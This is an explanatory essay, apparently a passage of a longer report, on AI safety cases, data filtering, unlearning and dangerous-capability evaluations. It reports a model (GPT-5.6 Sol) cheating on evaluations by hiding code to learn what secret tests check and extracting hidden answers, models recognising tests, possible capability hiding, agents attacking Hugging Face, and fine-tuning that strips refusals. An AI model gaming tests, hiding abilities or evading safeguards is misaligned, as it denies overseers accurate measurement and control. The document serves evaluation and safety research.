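They think a genuine inability case, with no assumptions about oversight, would be valuable to every company that builds on a model, because it would hold wherever the model was used. But they expect such cases to stop being viable for the most capable systems, citing the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents showed when they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

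### What the AI literature ranks

Clymer and colleagues rate arguments on maximum strength, scalability (how capable a system the argument can cover), and practicality (how soon a developer could use it). The table lists their ratings for capability tests, control measures in general, and arguments that a model is not just pretending to be safe.

| Argument | Practicality | Maximum strength | Scalability |
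|---|---|---|---|
| The model fails tests for dangerous capabilities (inability) | moderate to strong | strong | weak |
| Control measures would stop it | moderate to strong | strong | moderate to strong |
| The model is not faking good behaviour (trustworthiness) | varies considerably | moderate | moderate |

An argument rated "strong" for maximum strength could by itself reduce the risk of catastrophe to an acceptable level. Inability and control both earn this rating because a developer can demonstrate a wide safety margin. In early 2024, for example, GPT-4 seemed far from being able to smuggle out its own weights. The two differ only in scalability, on which control rates higher, so these ratings do not support ranking inability above control.

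Clymer and colleagues order the arguments as a forecast. They expect that as AI systems become more powerful, developers will rely mostly on inability, then on control, then on trustworthiness, and eventually on the word of AI advisers that have earned trust. Buhl and colleagues likewise introduce safeguards as an argument for systems with much more dangerous capabilities than those of 2024.

The order of AI safety arguments resembles the hierarchy of controls because both begin with the danger being absent, but people move down the two lists for different reasons. A workshop owner moves from eliminating a solvent to using it in a sealed machine because he can't do without it, and he is supposed to explain why. An AI developer moves from inability arguments to control arguments by training a more capable model, and the order doesn't require the developer to show that anybody needed the extra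 capability. Kletz wanted designers to question how much hazardous material a plant holds, whereas the AI order takes growing capability as given and describes which arguments will be left.

Schulz ranks the same four types of argument by how hard they are to make. He writes that if a system cannot cause a catastrophe, proving this is easier than proving it trustworthy, so a developer needs the other arguments only once the inability argument no longer holds. He sees signs that this is happening. In 2025 Anthropic put its model Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because of its improved abilities in weapons-related fields, and OpenAI added monitors to GPT-5 that look for dangerous biological and chemical information.

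Schulz's ordering is reasonable for a model as weak as GPT-2. It is less helpful for a model near the threshold, where an inability argument may be the hardest to make. Also, an argument isn't reliable just because it is easy to make.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues call inability, control and alignment a "three-level safety argument type hierarchy". They use the phrase in passing, while checking that their robot case agrees with earlier work, and don't say what the hierarchy ranks. They moved their own case from the top level to the middle one because the middle one looked easier to defend.

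*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) draws the levels differently, separating control arguments from "intrinsic" ones, which appeal to something inside the model. Its two examples of intrinsic arguments are that a system is incapable of serious harm however anyone modifies or uses it, and that its training makes it refuse forbidden requests "across tested scenarios". Further training can undo a refusal, and a clever prompt can sometimes get round one, but the claim of incapability is meant to hold in both cases. If developers ranked intrinsic arguments above control arguments, by analogy with built-in safety in a machine, refusal training would rank as high as a real lack of ability.

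Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases mostly judge a finished model, and they also criticize how some of the arguments are built. In a published template for arguing that a model cannot help with cyberattacks, they found a claim of no risk with no argument linking it to the evidence. Their own example, about weapons knowledge, draws on both inability and safeguards. They accept that developers can't completely keep such knowledge out of the training data, so they reduce the risk by training the model to refuse, then add a further method of safety training for what remains. A named person then has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

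Clymer and colleagues are more willing to treat the arguments as alternatives. They suggest that a regulator could turn a safety case into a fixed rule, under which a system is probably safe if either it can't copy itself and survive unaided, or its weights are secure and the developer monitors it well. ONR's inspectors would not accept this either/or approach from a nuclear operator, who has to add lower-ranked measures wherever they contribute to defence in depth. Feakins and colleagues reject fixed rules because a safety case is supposed to change with the system.

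### Two thresholds for one model

Anthropic makes both kinds of claim about a single model. Its safety policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for making known weapons and CB-2 for making novel ones. In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's tests and risks, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it did not cross the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic therefore relies on safeguards for known weapons, and for novel weapons it also makes an inability claim.

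The CB-1 decision requires little evidence about the model, because if Anthropic is wrong to treat it as capable, the result is some unnecessary safeguards. The CB-2 judgement requires more, because an error there would leave people without protection they need. Anthropic described it as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The claim is therefore narrower than the inability claims that Clymer and colleagues describe, since it places the model below the CB-2 threshold but within a range that Anthropic already considers dangerous.

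An inability claim can become easier to defend without any change in the model if the threshold is reworded. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policies, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that Anthropic had recently reworded its CB-2 threshold. The old wording concerned a model that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new wording requires a model that can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, and ConductAtlas gives its own reading only medium confidence. If that reading is right, a model that helps moderately resourced teams a great deal without replacing the specialists might have met the old threshold but not the new one.

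The evidence for the CB-2 judgement comes from tests. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the next version, says that Anthropic used several evaluations, some automated and some run with people. The review highlights Anthropic's dependence on evaluations that take a lot of human work. As far as the reviewers knew, the newest automated test for this threshold first appeared in the May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8. A developer can repeat an automated test on every new model with little effort, but studies with human experts are slow, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 less than three months after Mythos 5.

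Safeguard claims rest on a different kind of evidence. The June card reports that Fable 5's classifiers, programs that screen how people use the model, are effective at detecting its use for cyberattacks. Anthropic can check this by running the classifiers on a collection of harmful and harmless requests and counting the mistakes. Because this test measures the classifiers, its result would still hold if the model were twice as capable, provided that the requests looked the same.

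Comparing Claude Fable 5.1 with Claude Mythos 5.1 helps separate evidence of inability from evidence of safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* for the two (2026) describes them as configurations of the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. If Mythos can do a task and Fable can't, the difference is due to the safeguards. A developer who tested only Fable could mistake a working filter for a missing ability.

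Anthropic has also argued by comparison. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) says that the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 shows no new worrying alignment properties. A model that is weaker in every respect than one already judged safe needs little further argument. But a model that is no more capable overall may still be better at particular tasks, so this kind of comparison can't replace a test of the specific ability that a threshold concerns.

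If the CB-2 judgement is wrong, Fable's additional biology safeguards may still block some of the dangerous help, while Mythos has fewer safeguards. Both releases rest on the same judgement about the same model, but an error would do more harm with Mythos, so Anthropic needs better evidence of inability to justify releasing it.

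## Which AI measures resemble removing a hazard

The filters that stop Claude Fable 5.1 from helping with some biology tasks don't reduce the underlying model's capabilities, so they resemble a guard on a factory machine. AI developers have other measures that come closer to removing the hazard. The industrial case for elimination supports a claim that a model is unable to cause harm only if the claim rests on one of those measures.

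To judge whether an AI measure resembles removing a hazard, it helps to ask whether it removes anything from the model and whether the result would survive later changes, such as someone with the weights training the model further or a customer connecting it to a search engine. The second question resembles CCPS's requirement that a reduction in hazard be permanent.

### Earlier uses of the ranking

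In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, applied four strategies from safety engineering to machine learning. The first was inherently safe design, which means leaving the hazard out, as when a builder fills an airship with helium instead of hydrogen. Varshney was concerned that programs that make predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, may rely on misleading patterns in their data. His candidates for inherently safe design were models that people can read and models that use only factors that cause the outcome.

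The hazard Varshney addressed was quite different from the dangerous capabilities that developers now argue about. A perfectly readable model that predicts how toxic a chemical is would do better by Varshney's standard than an unreadable model with no knowledge of chemistry.

The European Union has put a version of the ranking into law. Article 9(5) of its AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as is technically feasible. They must then control the risks they can't eliminate, and give information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations that use the system. ISO/IEC Guide 51 has the same order. Like chemical engineers, the legislators put elimination and reduction in the same step, so a provider can comply with that step and still leave some of the hazard in place.

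High-risk systems include software for certain listed uses, such as screening job applicants, and safety components of products such as lifts. The duty was due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for the product components. A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models. It requires developers of the most capable ones to assess and mitigate systemic risks but sets no order of preference among measures, so the clause closest to the hierarchy of controls doesn't apply directly to a model like Claude.

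### From not building a model to usage rules

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, surveyed company practice in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025). It reported that companies limit what a model can do, train it to behave, screen its use, restrict access to it and help outsiders defend themselves. The table sets the main measures beside the workplace hierarchy, though some placements are debatable.

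| Measure | Nearest industrial level | Does it remove anything from the model? | Does the result survive a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not building the model | Elimination | There is no model | Yes, until someone else builds one |
| Building a narrower model | Substitution | It never gains some abilities | Uncertain, since further training might add them |
| Filtering the training data | Between elimination and substitution | Much of the targeted knowledge | For a limited amount of retraining, but not if a user supplies the information |
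| Removing knowledge after training | Disputed | Perhaps only the route to the knowledge | Usually not |
| Training the model to refuse | Engineering control, though disputed | No | Not if someone retrains it |
| Classifiers on requests and answers | Engineering control | No | Not if someone runs the weights without them |
| Access limits | Engineering or administrative control | No | Only while the weights are secure |
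| Usage rules | Administrative control | No | Only if users obey |

The Forum's list leaves out not building a model, because it covers measures for models that a company has already decided to build. Not building a model is the only measure that needs no test to show that it worked, since nobody can prompt, retrain or steal a model that doesn't exist.

A developer can instead build a narrower model, for instance by distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers. The Forum imagines a model that excels at medical diagnosis but lacks the knowledge to help with biological weapons. It treats the idea as exploratory because nobody knows how easily someone could rebuild the missing abilities, and because a company would need many such models to serve all its customers.

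A model's narrowness is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A protein language model learns from protein sequences instead of ordinary text, so it can't write an email or a computer virus. But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that someone could misuse such models to help design a dangerous pathogen. A developer has to compare the dangers of a narrower model with those of the model it replaces, as the workshop owner had to compare his detergent with the solvent.

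Among measures that still leave a developer with a general-purpose model, filtering the training data arguably comes closest to elimination, and researchers have tested it in some detail. Unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge after training, may be more like locking the drums of solvent in a cupboard than taking them off the site. The Forum warns that a small amount of targeted training may restore what the developer removed, and that the model may work it out again from neighbouring knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, attribute the difficulty of unlearning to how models store what they learn, which makes it hard to remove a single ability.

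Researchers disagree about how to classify refusal training. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* treats a trained refusal as intrinsic, on the ground that it makes unsafe actions "inherently infeasible", but counts the refusal as a control if a filter or other software around the model produces it. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, group refusal training with filters and classifiers because all of these restrict the model's output and leave the capability intact.

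Roland and colleagues' grouping fits the industrial ranking better. An automatic brake on a saw is part of the machine, but the blade is still just as sharp. Refusal training comes close to the CDC's ideal of a control built into the original design, but it doesn't prevent tampering once someone has the weights.

Classifiers that screen requests and answers are engineering controls of the kind chemical engineers call active. They let some harmful requests through and block some harmless ones. Access limits are a mix of engineering and administrative controls. Isolating a model from the internet is like enclosing a machine, while checking who a customer is resembles keeping untrained staff out of a room. Usage rules are administrative controls, like warning signs. The help that developers give to outsiders, such as early warnings and defensive tools, is perhaps the closest thing to protective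 equipment, because it protects people after the other measures have failed.

The lower levels of the hierarchy depend on people's behaviour, both in factories and in AI. A factory worker who forgets her respirator still wants to avoid the vapour, but someone seeking an AI's help with an attack wants the answer, so he'll ignore the usage rules and look for a way around the filter.

Even so, the Forum reports that developers rely more on measures applied after deployment than on limiting what a model can do, because they can implement and assess those measures more reliably. This is close to the reverse of the industrial order. If the Forum is right, it is currently hardest to show that measures near the top of the ranking work.

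### The Deep Ignorance experiment

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering by training several language models from scratch. The researchers came mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and learned from 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The team trained one model on unfiltered data and removed documents related to biological threats before training the others.

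The team used another language model to draw up a blocklist of terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A program then flagged any document containing two or more of those terms. Under the stronger filter, the team discarded every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the main training set. Under the weaker one, a classifier rechecked the flagged documents in the last phase of training and kept about half of them. The two-stage filter used less than 1 per cent of the computation that training did.

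The team tested the models on proxy knowledge, meaning facts that are harmless in themselves but related to the dangerous ones. The usual multiple-choice test was easy to cheat, since always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent, compared with 25 for guessing. The team therefore kept only the 868 questions that three other models couldn't answer from the options alone, and made a second set of 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the options together.

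On the second set, the filtered models scored at about chance. On the multiple-choice set, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but circuit breaking, a method that disrupts how a trained model processes dangerous material, lowered scores further. The filtered models showed no apparent loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

Filtering's advantage was clearest when the team tried to teach the models the filtered-out material. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps (weight updates) of further training on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats, whereas others had undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps. When the team trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the filtered models learned nothing dangerous, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. A company that adapted a model with circuit breaking to its own documents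 might therefore remove the safeguard by accident.

The filter's resistance to retraining is impressive compared with other methods but modest in absolute terms, as O'Brien and colleagues say. The retraining used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training. Their four runs took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a single run would cost about $50. Undoing the filter takes so little computing time that it is closer to overfilling a tank than to installing a larger one.

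O'Brien and colleagues reply that the main obstacle is obtaining the text. The public test and its associated dataset cost more than 200,000 dollars to make, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. If they are right, a filtered model's protection depends partly on how hard it is to find the missing documents, which could change even if the model doesn't.

They also found that the filtered models could still use dangerous information when given it. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. Given the abstract, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking made models fail even with the abstract, so each method partly made up for the other's weakness, but no model withstood retraining combined with supplied text. Filtering had removed knowledge but not the ability to read and apply a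 biology paper. A plant that stores no methyl isocyanate but has kept the reactors that use it is in a similar position, because the next delivery makes it dangerous again.

How much this matters depends on who can get the information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person can also find anything a search tool can find, so the model may add little. They even see an advantage for models that a company keeps on its own servers, because the company could connect a filtered model to a restricted library for trusted users only.

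O'Brien and colleagues also trained filtered models on deliberately false documents about biological threats, hoping to make the models' ignorance more durable, but this often increased their scores instead. Models that other researchers had trained on data without toxic text didn't consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents but fails for general tendencies that a model can pick up anywhere. If so, a developer who regards bad aims as the hazard can't expect to filter them out in the same way.

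### Later work on filtering

Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents from the training data, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, had the medical ability that an unfiltered model would reach with one seven-thousandth of the computation. For whole-document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. The effect grew with model size. Restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as many tokens after token filtering as after a leading unlearning method.

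The token-filtered models were also easier to train to refuse medical questions, which is surprising because a model might be expected to need some knowledge of a subject to recognise it. Rathi and Radford still call filtering "a blunt instrument". Their classifier removed text about medicine, but a developer wants to remove whatever teaches a dangerous skill, and the two may not be the same. The Forum also worries that a model could assemble a dangerous ability from documents that are each harmless.

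The results for protein models are less encouraging. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters without viral proteins. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins but stayed about as good at predicting others, and here too the gap widened with model size. But retraining on the excluded proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, for less than 80 dollars of computing time even in the largest model. The cost rose with model size and might become an obstacle for much larger models. A shortage of text to retrain on might protect a language model, but most of the relevant protein sequences are public.

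*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) goes further and concludes that removing information from a model can't by itself guarantee that the model will be slow to relearn it. The resistance in *Deep Ignorance* may therefore owe little to the documents that were filtered out. Rosati and colleagues' paper is recent and its strongest conclusions rest on a few runs, but an inability claim based on filtering would have to address its argument.

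Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression, training the model to do badly on medical text while it learned everything else. With a model of 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as when filtering was used alone. The more durable method in their comparison therefore added a safeguard to removal, much as a plant might cut its stock of a chemical and also add something to neutralise what is left.

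To make dangerous knowledge removable, Roland and colleagues steered what a model learned about virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and one specialised kind of code into separate modules during training. With a module switched off, the model behaved much like one trained on filtered data and resisted a small amount of retraining about as well.

This method's place in the industrial hierarchy depends on what the developer does next. If the company publishes the weights without the virology module, it has removed the module from every published copy. If it keeps the complete model on its servers and switches the module off for ordinary customers, an employee can switch it on again, so the arrangement belongs with the access limits.

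### The cost of removing a useful ability

When the workshop owner replaces his solvent with a detergent, he still gets clean parts, because the solvent's toxicity was a side effect. But an AI model's dangerous abilities are often also useful, just as petrol is useful because it is flammable. As the Forum notes, knowledge of pathogens helps a model assist with vaccines as well as weapons, and knowledge of software weaknesses helps both defenders and attackers. Removing all such knowledge would "severely degrade model usefulness" in medicine, science and security.

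The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* lost nothing measurable in general ability, but general tests are poorly suited to detecting a loss that mainly affects biologists. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a method that moves hazardous knowledge into removable parts of a model. After the method removed biological knowledge, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57 to 75 per cent of the drop in a broad test of knowledge, although they made up only 15 per cent of the questions. Per question, the loss in those subjects was roughly 7 to 17 times as large as in the others, so a developer who quoted only the overall score would hide most of the damage.

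Eliminating hazardous knowledge from a model probably does less damage to its useful abilities where that knowledge is more specialised. Detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses comes from a fairly small and recognisable set of documents. Skill at attacking computers, however, overlaps with programming skill, which is one of the main things customers pay for, so a filter strict enough to remove it would probably also remove much of the model's programming skill.

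Several researchers respond to this drawback by giving different users different versions of the model. Rathi and Radford suggest offering the public a filtered version and reserving a fully capable one for people the company trusts. That is sensible, but the hazard remains in the second model, behind an access limit. The company can make an inability claim for the public version but needs a safeguard claim for the other.

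### Hazards that other models still have

If a workshop stops using trichloroethylene, its workers stop breathing it, even if the factory across the road still uses it. But someone whom one AI model can't help can try another, so the effect of removing an ability from one model depends on which other models have it and how easily people can get access to those models.

Models with published weights matter most here because their developers can't recall the copies. O'Brien and colleagues, citing research from 2024, wrote that such models tended to lag six to twelve months behind the best closed ones. Maiwald and colleagues wrote in 2026 that open models may spread the dual-use abilities of leading systems "a few months after their release". If one developer filters its leading model and the makers of open models don't filter theirs, the benefit may last only as long as that lag. If every leading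 developer filters, the benefit could last much longer, but no single company can promise that the others will do so.

When a company filters knowledge out of a model and publishes the weights, a person who wants that knowledge can download an older, unfiltered model of similar ability instead. The filter makes a difference mainly when the new model is better than any already available, which is also when its developer has the most to lose by giving up a useful skill.

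The inability claim may still be true and well supported even if the measure prevented little harm, because a model that can't help with a weapon still can't when its rivals can. The case is different when the danger is what a model might do by itself. A model that lacks the skill to sabotage its developer's computers can't sabotage them, whatever other companies' models can do, so a developer who has removed that skill is in much the same position as the workshop owner.

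## Why a missing capability is hard to prove and may not stay missing

A plant operator can weigh a tank to check how much of a hazardous chemical it holds, but a developer who believes that a model lacks a dangerous skill has to give the model tasks and see what it does. Anyone can download the parameters of an open model, but nobody can yet tell from reading them whether the model could find a mistake in a laboratory protocol.

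A model's failure on a capability test may mean only that the tester worded the request badly, left out a tool the model needed, or gave up too early. The amount of methyl isocyanate in a tank, by contrast, doesn't depend on how an inspector phrases her questions.

### Bringing out what a model can do

Elicitation means bringing out the most a model can do in a test. Under-elicitation means the model could have done better than its results suggest.

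Refusals provide the clearest cases. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of its language model gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested it on questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, on which they estimated that human experts score roughly 20 per cent. The version meant for release scored zero because it declined to answer. After the researchers trained it to comply and gave it extra training in biology, it scored higher than the experts. A tester who had seen only the zero might have reported a very wide gap between this model and a dangerous one.

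Refusals are easy to spot, but it is harder to notice that a model would have succeeded with a web browser, a better way of splitting up the task, or fifty more attempts. Testers have a few weeks to try these changes before a release, while far more users can try them for as long as the model is available.

A model may also recognise a test and act differently than it would in ordinary use. METR (2026), which tests frontier models, reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about its test environment. That doesn't show that the model held anything back, and METR didn't claim that it had. But a failed test supports an inability claim only if the model was trying, and working harder to elicit a skill may not help if the model is hiding it. Even fine-tuning on demonstrations, which Clymer and colleagues require, gives strong evidence only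 about the strategies demonstrated, and a model might know one that the red team didn't think to demonstrate.

### What a negative result is worth

Some invented numbers show how much a developer can learn from failed attempts. Suppose she wants to claim that her model can't carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. Her testers give it 300 attempts at a proxy task, and it fails every time. If the model's chance of success on each attempt is *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 failures in a row is

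(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

which is about 5 per cent when *p* is 0.01. She can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the success rate is below about 1 per cent.

A success rate of 1 per cent can still be dangerous, because an attacker who tried a hundred times would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Wallace and colleagues estimated from real data that gpt-oss would need about 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. They thought that a well-funded attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for weaknesses, but that hundreds of failures on a live system would probably deter someone who wanted to stay hidden.

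The 1 per cent limit also applies only to the method her testers used. If they made 3,000 attempts and the model still failed every time, the limit would fall to 0.1 per cent, but they would know no more about prompts they hadn't thought of. To allow for that, the developer needs to estimate how often her whole testing effort would miss the capability in a model that had it. Suppose the tests would miss it 20 per cent of the time and never report a capability that isn't there.

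She also needs a prior, meaning how likely she thought the capability was before testing. If her prior was 50 per cent, then 500 out of 1,000 such models would have the capability, and the tests would miss it in 100 of them. The 500 models without it would all test negative, so 100 of the 600 negative results would be wrong, or about 17 per cent. With a prior of 10 per cent, only 100 models would have the capability and the tests would miss it in 20 of them, so 20 of the 920 negative results would be wrong, or about 2 per cent.

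The table gives the chance that the capability exists after a negative result, for these and other invented figures.

| How often testing misses a real capability | Prior of 50% | Prior of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 17% | 2% |
| 50% | 33% | 5% |

If the developer initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the model has the capability, and her test would miss it 20 per cent of the time, lowering that initial estimate to 10 per cent would make a negative result more convincing than cutting the miss rate to 5 per cent would. Her confidence that the model lacks the capability may therefore depend more on what she knew before the test than on the test itself.

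A model that fails much easier versions of a dangerous task has a wide safety margin, which is one good reason to set a low prior on its having the dangerous skill. But these failures lower the prior only if their cause is different from whatever might hide the skill. A model that refuses everything, or whose tools are broken, will fail the easy tasks too. Testers can check for this with a positive control, as a chemist would. They give the model harmless tasks it is known to be capable of, using the same set-up, and if it fails, something is wrong with the set-up.

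Nobody knows the miss rate. The developer could hire a second team of testers, and if its misses were independent of the first team's, both teams would miss a real capability only 4 per cent of the time. If the odds were even before testing, two negative results would then leave a 4 per cent chance that the capability exists. But two teams using the same public tools in the same month are likely to miss the same things. If the second team missed everything the first had missed, the chance that the capability exists would stay at 17 per cent.

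### OpenAI's worst-case test of an open model

OpenAI had a strong reason to elicit as much capability as it could from gpt-oss, because it could not take back the weights after publishing them. Wallace and colleagues therefore simulated an attacker with machine learning expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They called their method malicious fine-tuning and used OpenAI's own training software for it.

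The researchers tested whether such an attacker could raise the model to "High", a level of dangerous capability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers first rewarded the model for complying, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without hurting its performance on a general science test.

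For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to use a web browser, answer specialist questions, and find mistakes that another of its models, o3, had inserted into published laboratory protocols. It compared the fine-tuned model with o3 because it had judged o3 to be below High. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of the four main biology tests and did worse on the other three. The two were about equal on a further set of tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks.

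For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained gpt-oss on 264 puzzles that require breaking into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. The model improved slightly at most. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete an attack on any of five practice networks without hints, although OpenAI rated four of the networks as easy. Most of the failures had little to do with hacking. For example, the model wasted time on slow commands or gave up too soon on approaches that were working. Training on examples of successful attacks and letting the model choose among several possible next steps added no more than four percentage points.

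OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. This is a strict inability claim because it is meant to hold even for someone who has the weights and can retrain them.

The claim had much better support in cybersecurity than in biology. A model that can't break into an easy practice network is well below the High threshold. In biology the margin was thin, as METR (2025) explained in its review of the study's methods. o3, the model OpenAI used for comparison, had already scored above the expert level on three of four biology tests. The fourth, which tested finding mistakes in protocols, therefore seemed especially important in deciding whether a model counted as High. An early version of that test had overstated the models' scores,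 and OpenAI had to correct and rerun it. A month before the release, OpenAI had also begun treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology.

METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of the urgent ones. The one it considered only partly addressed concerned the threshold. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for High capability in biology in advance, but didn't tell METR what they were or how it had arrived at them. An outsider could therefore see how the model scored but not which score would have been too high.

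Outsiders also had little time. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that it could carry out in 14 working days. It limited the review to the attacker it had described, so METR did not examine what would happen if, for example, a biology start-up heavily retrained the model for its own purposes and published the result.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they might have fallen short. Their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they hadn't put back the material on weapons that OpenAI had filtered out before training the model. They had also roughly halved some of the biology data in the original training and found no visible effect on the model's performance in biology. The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* was far more thorough and had much clearer effects.

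OpenAI's researchers did not apply the same fine-tuning to rival open models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, which strengthens their claim that releasing it added little to the risk from models already available. But they warned against relying only on such comparisons. If every new open model is only slightly better than the last, each developer can truthfully say that its release changed little, even if the models eventually reach High capability.

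### Eleven hours or more than 270

The METR evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol ran into a different difficulty. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. OpenAI gave METR access to the finished model, a version with safeguards removed, and the model's written reasoning.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task it hid code in its early submissions to find out what the secret tests would check, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. It therefore had to decide how to score these attempts, and the estimate depended almost entirely on that decision:

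| How METR scored the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the measurements to those of a bathroom scale that gives a person's weight as 130 pounds barefoot and over 3,000 pounds in boots. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

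Counting cheating as failure is sensible when measuring how useful a model is, but less suitable for showing that it can't do something, because copying the answer doesn't show whether the model could have worked it out. Recording that attempt as a failure makes the model look less capable, and an inability claim should err toward overstating capability. Leaving the cheating out is more accurate, but it removed all the data from several of the longest tasks, which matter most for a capable model. The cheating also demonstrated skill at finding hidden source code, which is useful to an attacker.

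METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach "Critical", OpenAI's highest level of concern for that ability. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which gave it no reason to expect a sudden jump. In the terms of the invented example, the conclusion came mostly from the prior. It may well have been right, but it depended mostly on how fast AI usually improves, so it would be least reliable for a model that broke the trend.

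METR found even the model's misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI could detect open cheating, it would probably also detect worse tendencies. METR would worry more about a later model that appeared to behave much better, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

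### How a true claim lapses

Suppose OpenAI was right about gpt-oss in August 2025. The weights are the same today, but people have more ways to use them. Wallace and colleagues pointed out that other researchers had got better results than a simpler setup like theirs by having one copy of a model keep track of a task and hand parts of it to other copies. Better software of this kind can make an old model more capable without changing its weights.

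Later training can also supply a missing capability. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to teach gpt-oss to hack using examples from an internal predecessor of o3, and found that this training didn't help. Someone who repeated the experiment now could use examples from a much stronger model, so we can't tell from the 2025 result whether such training would help today.

People often state findings about one model as claims about "AI" or "current models". The findings remain true of the model tested, but the broader claims go out of date when a better model appears, sometimes before the study is published. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) measures this delay in medicine. The average study in early 2023 tested a model about four months old, and by the second quarter of 2026 the figure was about eighteen months. Randomised trials, the most careful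 studies, were among the slowest. The median trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint, which is posted before peer review. A developer who wants evidence from randomised trials may therefore have to accept results for an obsolete model.

### A laboratory trial of novices

The best-known trial of whether AI helps beginners with dangerous biology shows that an inability is hard to prove and that the proof quickly goes out of date. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers randomly assigned 76 to use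 the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial tested the models' abilities rather than the filters.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the other group. The result surprised most experts, and several lowered their estimates of the risk.

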